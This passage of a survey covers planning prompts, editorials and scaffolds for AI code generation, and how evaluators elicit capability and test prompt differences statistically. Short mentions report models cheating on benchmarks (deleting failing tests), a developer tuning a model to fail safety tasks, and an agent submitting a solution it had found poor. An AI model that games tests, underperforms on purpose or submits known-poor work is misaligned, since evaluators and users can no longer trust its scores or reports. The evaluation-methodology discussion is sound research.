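Simply filtering on public tests gained 285 points, and the rest of o1-ioi's strategy added only 122. OpenAI concludes that habits like o3's self-testing removed the need for hand-built selection. But o3 had much more training than o1-ioi, so the comparison shows only that further training gained more than this strategy did. A similar strategy might still have improved o3's results.

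Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the 2025 IOI with GPT-OSS-120B. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. Gold required 73% of the points, and according to Ficek and colleagues, the model earns only about 41% with a single attempt per problem.

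Ficek and colleagues' own strategy, GenCorrect, works in five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the software picks ten that differ as much as possible and submits them. The scores and three of the earlier programs go into the prompt for the next round. Their larger model, with 550 billion parameters, scored 304 on the 2025 IOI with one attempt per problem, 344 after the first round and 502 after the fifth. Without GenCorrect, the model scored 505 when all 200 programs it wrote per problem counted, so GenCorrect achieved about the same score with 50 submissions.

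In August 2026, they ran a version of the system on that year's IOI problems before the organisers published them. It scored 535.4 points under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as Global Times reported in *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The organisers did not supervise the run, so it does not count in the official ranking.

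Reasoning models have also done well in programming contests. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals within the five hours that student teams get (*OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). It also reports that another OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals and beat every human finalist (*OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*).

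AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, where problems have no exact answer and the best solution wins. In the 2025 finals, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI reasoning model, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. An agent from Sakana AI has since won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using several companies' models and $1,300 of computation.

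Companies often keep their methods secret, so these wins show little about how much of the systems' success came from training and how much from strategy. In the two systems that NVIDIA's researchers describe, though, the model plans how to solve each problem, while the strategy handles attempts, diversity and feedback.

### Asking a reasoning model for an editorial

The contest study by Hadhoud and colleagues tested several reasoning models on writing code directly, from their own editorials, and from gold editorials. The table shows the percentage of the 83 problems that each of nine of these models solved, and how much reasoning the researchers' settings allowed.

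| Model | Reasoning setting | Direct | Own editorial | Gold editorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| o3 | Medium | 51.8 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chosen by the model | 43.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medium | 41.0 | 31.3 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen by the model | 38.6 | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medium | 33.7 | 27.7 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Provider's default | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
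| Claude Opus 4 | Up to 22,000 tokens | 21.7 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 22,000 tokens | 16.9 | 19.3 | 48.2 |

Together, the nine models solved 285 problems directly and 292 from their own editorials. DeepSeek-R1 gained 14, so the other eight had a net loss of seven. The changes range from a loss of eight problems to a gain of 14, so asking for an editorial clearly still affects some models with built-in reasoning.

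The losses came on harder problems. GPT-OSS-120B solved 16 of the 26 easiest problems either way, but fell from 14 to 9 on the middle third and from 4 to 1 on the hardest. o3 gained two problems on the easiest third and lost seven on the other two thirds. DeepSeek-R1 gained at every level, and half of its gain came on the easiest third, where it went from solving 16 problems to 23. With gold editorials it solved only 17 of the easiest problems.

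Commitment to a wrong plan could explain these losses but not why some models escape them. The following reasons for the split are conjecture.

Requesting the editorial and the code separately gives a reasoning model two rounds of reasoning. The second round is another chance to notice a mistake, and it starts from an organised explanation. This might help a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which failed many easy problems in direct generation that it could solve on a second pass. But the second request contains only the problem and the editorial, so the model no longer has any approaches it rejected or examples it worked through in the first round. In direct generation, all of that is still in its context when it writes the program.

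The amount of reasoning may matter too. The three models set to medium effort each lost between five and eight problems, while GPT-5, which ran at high effort, gained one. A model that adjusts its effort to the request might reason less when asked for an explanation than when asked for a working program, and then follow the explanation "exactly", as the coding prompt tells it to. But all three medium-effort models come from OpenAI, so something else in their training could be responsible. Running GPT-5 at medium effort and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort would help separate the effect of effort from that of training.

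Some of the differences may have nothing to do with planning. Across all conditions, Hadhoud and colleagues found 91 replies that contained no C++ program. Some replies described the problem as too hard, while others stopped just before the code or used Python. Most came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these replies could partly explain o3's loss of five problems.

Gold editorials raised all nine scores by at least 12 points, so reasoning models still benefit from being given a correct plan, even where instructing them to plan does not help.

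### Step-by-step prompts and the developers' advice

The best-known planning instruction, "think step by step", never helped with all kinds of tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, combined results from over 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested the instruction to think step by step on models with and without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer. Ordinary models improved a little on average, mostly those that did not work step by step by default, but their answers became more variable. The test used graduate-level science questions, so it is only indirect evidence about writing code.

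OpenAI's 2025 guide to prompting its reasoning models recommends short, direct prompts and says that asking for step-by-step thinking is unnecessary because the models already reason internally. Anthropic advised in 2025 that Claude's thinking mode often works better with a general request to think deeply than with prescribed steps. The Wharton results and the losses of o3 and the two GPT-OSS models support this advice.

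The evidence is more mixed than this advice suggests, though. In the editorial study, Claude Opus 4 had its thinking mode on and still solved 25 problems instead of 18 when it explained its solution first, and DeepSeek-R1 gained twice as much. These results don't directly contradict the guides, because writing an editorial in a separate request is a much bigger change than adding a sentence that asks for careful thought. But someone testing a reasoning model on contest problems shouldn't assume that a separate plan is useless.

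### Plans in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, taking many steps to finish a task. A plan-first prompt tells the agent to write a plan before it changes any code. Many agents also have a plan mode, in which they can read files and search the project but not edit anything. The agent proposes a plan and starts work when the user approves it or asks for changes.

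In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a plan-first prompt on three OpenAI models from earlier that year, all set to high reasoning effort. The benchmark has 36 software problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and the code it wrote earlier, but it never sees the tests. For example, one problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other programming languages and then searches by code structure, which can force a rewrite if the first version was too narrow.

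The baseline prompt asks only for a program that meets the specification. The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct, and then tidy it up, and adds a list of style rules. A third prompt, aimed at bloated code, has similar style rules but no instruction to plan. In the table, "all tests" is the percentage of stages at which the program passed every test, including those from earlier stages, and "core tests" covers only behaviour stated in the current specification. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity in overly complicated functions, so lower is better.

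| Model | Prompt | All tests | Core tests | Erosion | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Baseline | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan first | 8.2 | 62.2 | 0.55 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Style rules | 11.2 | 57.1 | 0.42 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan first | 9.7 | 63.3 | 0.39 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | Style rules | 9.2 | 61.2 | 0.28 | $0.90 |
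| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan first | 8.2 | 67.3 | 0.29 | $1.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | Style rules | 9.2 | 63.3 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

With the plan-first prompt, all three agents completed fewer stages with every test passing, passed the core tests slightly more often, and wrote better-organised code at a slightly higher cost. GPT-5.5 dropped the most, from 29 fully correct stages to 16. Counting only fully correct stages exaggerates such differences, because a mistake in an early stage can cause test failures in every later one. The number of stages passing the core tests rose by only one to three, which is too little to count as a gain.

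Planning may not have caused the losses. GPT-5.5 lost almost as much with the style rules alone, and the two prompts share instructions about clean code. An agent that reorganises a working program to make it cleaner can break it, particularly in edge cases that only the hidden tests cover. Testing a prompt that asks only for a plan would show whether planning was the cause.

Neither prompt slowed the decline in code quality from one stage to the next. When the agent plans the first stage of the search tool, it can't allow for requirements it hasn't seen, beyond general precautions such as keeping the code for each language separate. The statement of a contest problem, by contrast, contains everything a plan needs.

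In 2025, Anthropic advised users to have its agent, Claude Code, read the relevant files and make a plan before coding, because it otherwise tends to start writing code immediately. An agent's plan can draw on information that the first prompt lacks, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice against prescribing steps to reasoning models. The agent has to read the project to know which functions exist, and in plan mode the user can correct a wrong assumption before any code depends on it. SlopCodeBench ran its agents without a person to review their plans, so its results apply to plan-first prompts but not to plan mode.

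### When thinking mode is off

Users sometimes turn thinking mode off to save time or money, and many cheaper models have no such mode. Older findings on planning prompts should apply best in these cases, but prompting a model to plan is a weak substitute for training it to reason. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same base model, and only R1 was trained to reason at length. In the editorial study, V3 solved half as many problems directly as R1 did. It solved 14.5% directly and 9.6% when working from its own editorials.

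The other ordinary models in that study did no better with plans. When the models wrote an editorial first, the average for all eight fell from 9.5% to 8.2%, although GPT-4.1's score rose from 13.3% to 17.1%. Giving them gold editorials raised the average to 20.5%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models with thinking mode off.

Two findings from ordinary models also carry over. A model without thinking mode can reason only in its visible reply, so a short token limit or an instruction to write only code leaves it no room to do so. A fixed output format such as JSON should also do more harm with thinking mode off, because with it on the model can choose its algorithm before it starts writing the output.

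## Prompt choice in the measurement of capability

A tester who tries a direct prompt, a restatement prompt and a planning prompt on the same model gets three scores but usually wants to publish one. Some ways of reducing the three scores to one raise the result even if the prompts make no difference to the model's performance.

### Fixed prompts, tuned prompts and oracles

Let s(i, j) be 1 if the program that the model writes with prompt j solves problem i, and 0 if it doesn't. The tester can report:

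- the fixed-prompt score, which is the average of s(i, 1) over the problems, where the tester settled on prompt 1 before the test
- the tuned score, which is the average of s(i, b), where prompt b did best on a separate set of problems
- the oracle score, which is the average over the problems of the largest of s(i, 1), s(i, 2) and so on, or in other words the share of problems that the model solves with at least one prompt

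The fixed-prompt score measures performance under one way of using the model. The tuned score estimates what someone with a well-prepared prompt will get on new problems of the same kind. The oracle score doesn't predict anyone's results on new problems, because the prompt for each problem is chosen after the results are known.

Luck alone can raise the oracle score substantially. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem, whatever the prompt. With three prompts, its chance of failing all three attempts at a problem is 0.5^3 = 0.125, so its oracle score is 87.5%. The table gives this model's average scores on 83 problems, including the score that results from the common mistake of trying every prompt on those problems and reporting the best result.

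| Score (%) | 3 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 50 | 50 |
| Prompt tuned on other problems | 50 | 50 |
| Best prompt on the same 83 problems | 55 | 60 |
| Oracle | 87.5 | 100 |

Choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same problems adds 5 to 10 points by luck. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 83 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average almost two standard deviations above the mean.

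Real models depend less on luck than a model with a 50% chance of solving every problem. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has the same average score, but extra attempts don't raise it. In the rewriting study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was closer to this second model. Six attempts per problem raised its score by only 11 points, to 54.8%, whereas it would have reached 97% if it had had the same chance of success on every problem. An oracle that picks the best of six prompts for each problem should therefore be compared with six attempts at one prompt, which have as many chances to succeed by luck. Users may also get little of an oracle's gain. In the same study, oracle selection gained 27.6 points, while a selection rule fixed in advance gained about 2 on new problems.

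Some people can use the best of many attempts, though. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when that fits the threat being tested, and gives coding as an example. Someone attacking a computer system can run each program and try another prompt if it fails. For that person, the share of problems solved with at least one of 20 prompts is a realistic score.

### What a fair comparison needs

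Both prompts should be tested on the same problems, and any tuning should use different ones. NAAIMES calls failing to separate tuning problems from test problems one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 2 to 5 problems for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the set for tuning, and the other 20% to 30% for the final score. On a set of 83 problems, that would leave 17 to 25 for the final score, each worth 4 to 6 percentage points. NAAIMES describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of problems usually matters more. With a small contest set, it makes more sense to tune on problems from other contests and keep all 83 for the final score.

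Both prompts also need the same amount of tuning. If a tester works through 20 versions of a planning prompt but writes the direct prompt in a minute, the difference in scores reflects the extra tuning as well as the planning.

Planning also uses tokens. Suppose a planned program takes 1,200 tokens and a direct one takes 300. A user who pays by the token can get four direct programs for the price of one planned program. If each direct program has an independent 30% chance of being correct, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four is correct. The user still has to identify a correct one, perhaps by running all four on the samples. The tester should therefore compare the prompts once with equal numbers of attempts, and again with equal numbers of tokens and the same method of choosing the final program. For a reasoning model, the token count has to include the hidden reasoning.

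METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives a way to check whether a token limit is distorting a comparison. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 was running short of tokens in Claude Code, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result.

The tester should run each program on the full hidden tests and state what "direct" meant, including whether the prompt forbade explanations, how long the reply could be, and whether thinking mode was on. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to name the company that ran the model, because providers may run the same model in a compressed form or with a lower input limit.

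One run is not enough even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most probable token. NAAIMES notes that outputs still vary, for example because of how the provider groups requests. Reruns also need a rule, because repeating only the failures gives the model extra attempts. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), the software repeated a task if the run had crashed or never started, but not because the answer was wrong.

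### Testing a difference on 83 problems

In a set of 83 problems, each one is worth 1.2 percentage points. Suppose a model solves five fewer problems when it plans first, a loss of 6.0 points. The two totals don't show how many individual results changed. The model could have failed nine problems that it solved without planning and solved four that it had failed.

McNemar's exact test, which Zhang and colleagues used, considers only the 13 problems whose result changed. If the prompts were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of four or fewer gains out of 13 is

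[C(13,0) + C(13,1) + C(13,2) + C(13,3) + C(13,4)] / 2^13 = (1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715) / 8192 ≈ 0.133

Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.27, so two equally good prompts would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. With one attempt per problem, a net change of five problems cannot reach this level. Even if the model lost five problems and gained none, p would be 2 × 0.5^5 = 0.0625. Six losses and no gains would give 0.031.

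This casts doubt on most of the changes in the editorial study by Hadhoud and colleagues. When they wrote their own editorials, 16 of the 19 models gained or lost at most five problems, including o3 and GPT-OSS-20B, which each lost five. The table shows what it would take for the other three changes to be significant.

| Model | Net change in problems solved | Significant if |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | +7 | it lost at most 1 problem |
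| GPT-OSS-120B | −8 | it gained at most 2 problems |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +14 | it lost at most 15 problems |

DeepSeek-R1 had solved only 24 problems directly, so its gain would be statistically significant even if it had lost half of them. The drop for GPT-OSS-120B is much less certain. Even if editorials made no difference to any of the 19 models tested, the chance that at least one would appear significant could be as high as 62%.

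Many other published gains are this small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three more of 175 LiveCodeBench problems when a story was added to the statement, and four more of 315 Codeforces problems with a plan and proof. GPT-4o solved ten more of 150 CodeContests problems with the checked plans of Lei and colleagues, but this gain is statistically significant only if the method failed on five or fewer problems that GPT-4o had solved directly. GPT-4o's loss of 29 Codeforces problems is almost certainly real. It would not be significant only if the plan had also let GPT-4o solve about 90 problems that it couldn't solve directly, and GPT-4o solved only 116 problems in total with the plan.

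A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the prompts are equally good. Suppose planning turns 10% of problems from failures into passes and 5% from passes into failures. On 83 problems, the tester would expect about eight gains and four losses, which gives p = 0.39. The tester would need about 470 problems for an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

A score near 50% on 83 problems has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Zhang and colleagues used 1,064 problems to bring it down to about 3. Much of that margin comes from how easy or hard the chosen problems are. Both prompts face the same problems, so comparing their results problem by problem makes small sets more useful. METR made the same argument about comparing models when it replied to a critic in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*. It conceded that the error bars on its scores are large,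 but said that they come mostly from the set of tasks, so the differences between models are generally significant.

McNemar's test needs one result per problem. With five runs, the tester can instead calculate the difference between the two pass rates on each problem. A problem that the model solves in four of five direct attempts and two of five planned ones counts as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The tester draws 83 problems at random from the set, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. After several thousand such draws, the difference is significant if the middle 95% of the averages doesn't include zero. Starace used this method with 5,000 draws and kept all the attempts at a question together, because three attempts at one question are weaker evidence than one attempt at each of three questions.

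More runs reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but not the noise from the choice of problems. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. With enough runs, a tester could determine almost exactly how two prompts compare on the 83 problems and still not know how they compare on contest problems in general.

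### What evaluators ask for

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have strong reasons to care about elicitation, because a low score from a poor prompt could make a dangerous model look safe. In guidelines from METR (2024), evaluators start with the best scaffold available. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. At a minimum, it should let the model reason step by step and use a command line. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators should use the one that scores highest. They then tune on a development set and sort the remaining failures into three groups:

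- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, for example when a bug cuts off the instructions. Evaluators may fix these even during the final test and rerun the task, or simply count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. Evaluators try to reduce them on the development set, but leave them alone in the final test.
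- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. METR's examples include an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

A planning prompt that helps a model solve some problems but makes it fail others it had solved looks like a tradeoff. METR gives evaluators two options for tradeoffs. They can look for a reasonable fix on the development set and accept the remaining failures, which gives a tuned score. Or they can treat the failures as spurious and fix them during the final test. With prompts, this would mean switching to another prompt whenever one fails, which gives an oracle score.

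METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It acknowledges in its *Autonomy Evals Guide* that the method can overestimate a model's capability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss failures that have an easy fix.

The British AI Security Institute gives its researchers a checklist for elicitation experiments. They should set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They should also try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought, and report negative results as well as positive ones. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, with the reason for each change. Readers could then see whether a published score was the best of two prompts or the best of 50. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to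 report the reasoning effort next to the score.

Developers' safety frameworks also address elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026.

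Outside evaluators often depend on what the developer tells them. METR based its conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and expected capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. How much the reviewers can learn about weak elicitation depends on whether they can run their own tests.

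### How large the gaps are

On programming tasks, the gap between light and thorough elicitation can be large. Starace cites a 2025 result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs reported in open-source projects. The model solved 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with thorough.

Starace's own experiment uses GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. It ran five models, with reasoning mode off, in three scaffolds each. In the simplest, called ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result, and decides what to do next. In another, the model writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. The most elaborate has a planner, an actor and a rater.

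On the harder of the two levels, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. These results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the same level, planning first was both Gemini's highest-scoring scaffold and its cheapest. Starace also wrongly predicted that planning first would do best on tasks with files to read.

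Part of these gaps may come from differences in tools rather than in how the model organised its work. In Starace's comparison, the ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor.

METR found much smaller differences between scaffolds that developers had already worked on. It compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with METR's scaffold in 14.5%.

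Planning caused trouble in at least one of these runs. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to reopen items it has already ticked off. This looks like the same problem that seems to hurt models on contest problems when they commit to a wrong plan.

The blog post *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with Claude Opus scoring 42% in a minimal scaffold and 78% in Claude Code on the CORE-Bench benchmark. This is weaker evidence than METR's because the post relays another author's results with little detail about the method. The two findings are compatible, since a bare scaffold can greatly lower a model's score while two well-developed ones may differ very little. The same could be true of prompts for contest problems, where an instruction to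 write only code is the closest thing to a bare scaffold.

How a tester scores the results can matter even more than the choice of prompt. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs that involved cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, eWeek reported in July 2026. In a programming benchmark, cheating might mean deleting the tests that a program fails.

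### Best scores and typical scores

People disagree about whether a report should give the best score that a tester found or the score an ordinary user would get.

The argument for the best score is strongest in safety testing. METR (2024) points out that once a model is widely available, many people will try many ways to bring out its abilities, and some may modify the model itself. An evaluator who tries one prompt will probably find less than they do. Actively trying to bring out a model's abilities also makes it harder for a developer to pass a safety test by adjusting the model to fail the tasks in it. NAAIMES adds that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one.

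Small shortfalls in elicitation can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine settings, such as tools and reasoning mode. If each setting retains 95% of a model's performance, the model keeps 63% overall, and if each retains 90%, it keeps 39%. They warn that this calculation assumes the settings act independently, which isn't true in practice.

The argument for typical scores starts from who will use them. A company that wants to know how well a model will write code for its staff learns little from a score that took an expert weeks of tuning to reach. NAAIMES wants tests to resemble real use as far as is practical, and says that elicitation does not always mean looking for the upper limit of a model's abilities. Even in tests for misuse, the right amount of effort to spend on elicitation depends on the attacker, because malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation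 and in the computing power they can afford, as the AI Security Institute notes.

A tuned prompt can also hide contamination, where the training data included the test problems or their solutions. For example, a prompt that names the contest and asks for "the official solution" might score highest because it helps the model recall a published program. Testing on held-out problems wouldn't expose this if they came from the same old contests, because the model could have memorised those too. METR (2024) lists possible signs of memorisation, including long verbatim quotations from existing solutions. A tester can also run both prompts on problems published after the model's training. If the tuned prompt's lead disappears on these, much of it probably came from recall.

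The two sides want answers to different questions, but a tester who has tuned a prompt properly already has most of the data both need, because the direct prompt is usually the baseline. The tester can publish both scores, along with the number of prompts tried in tuning and the settings used for the direct prompt. Those settings should match what users have, including the default thinking mode.
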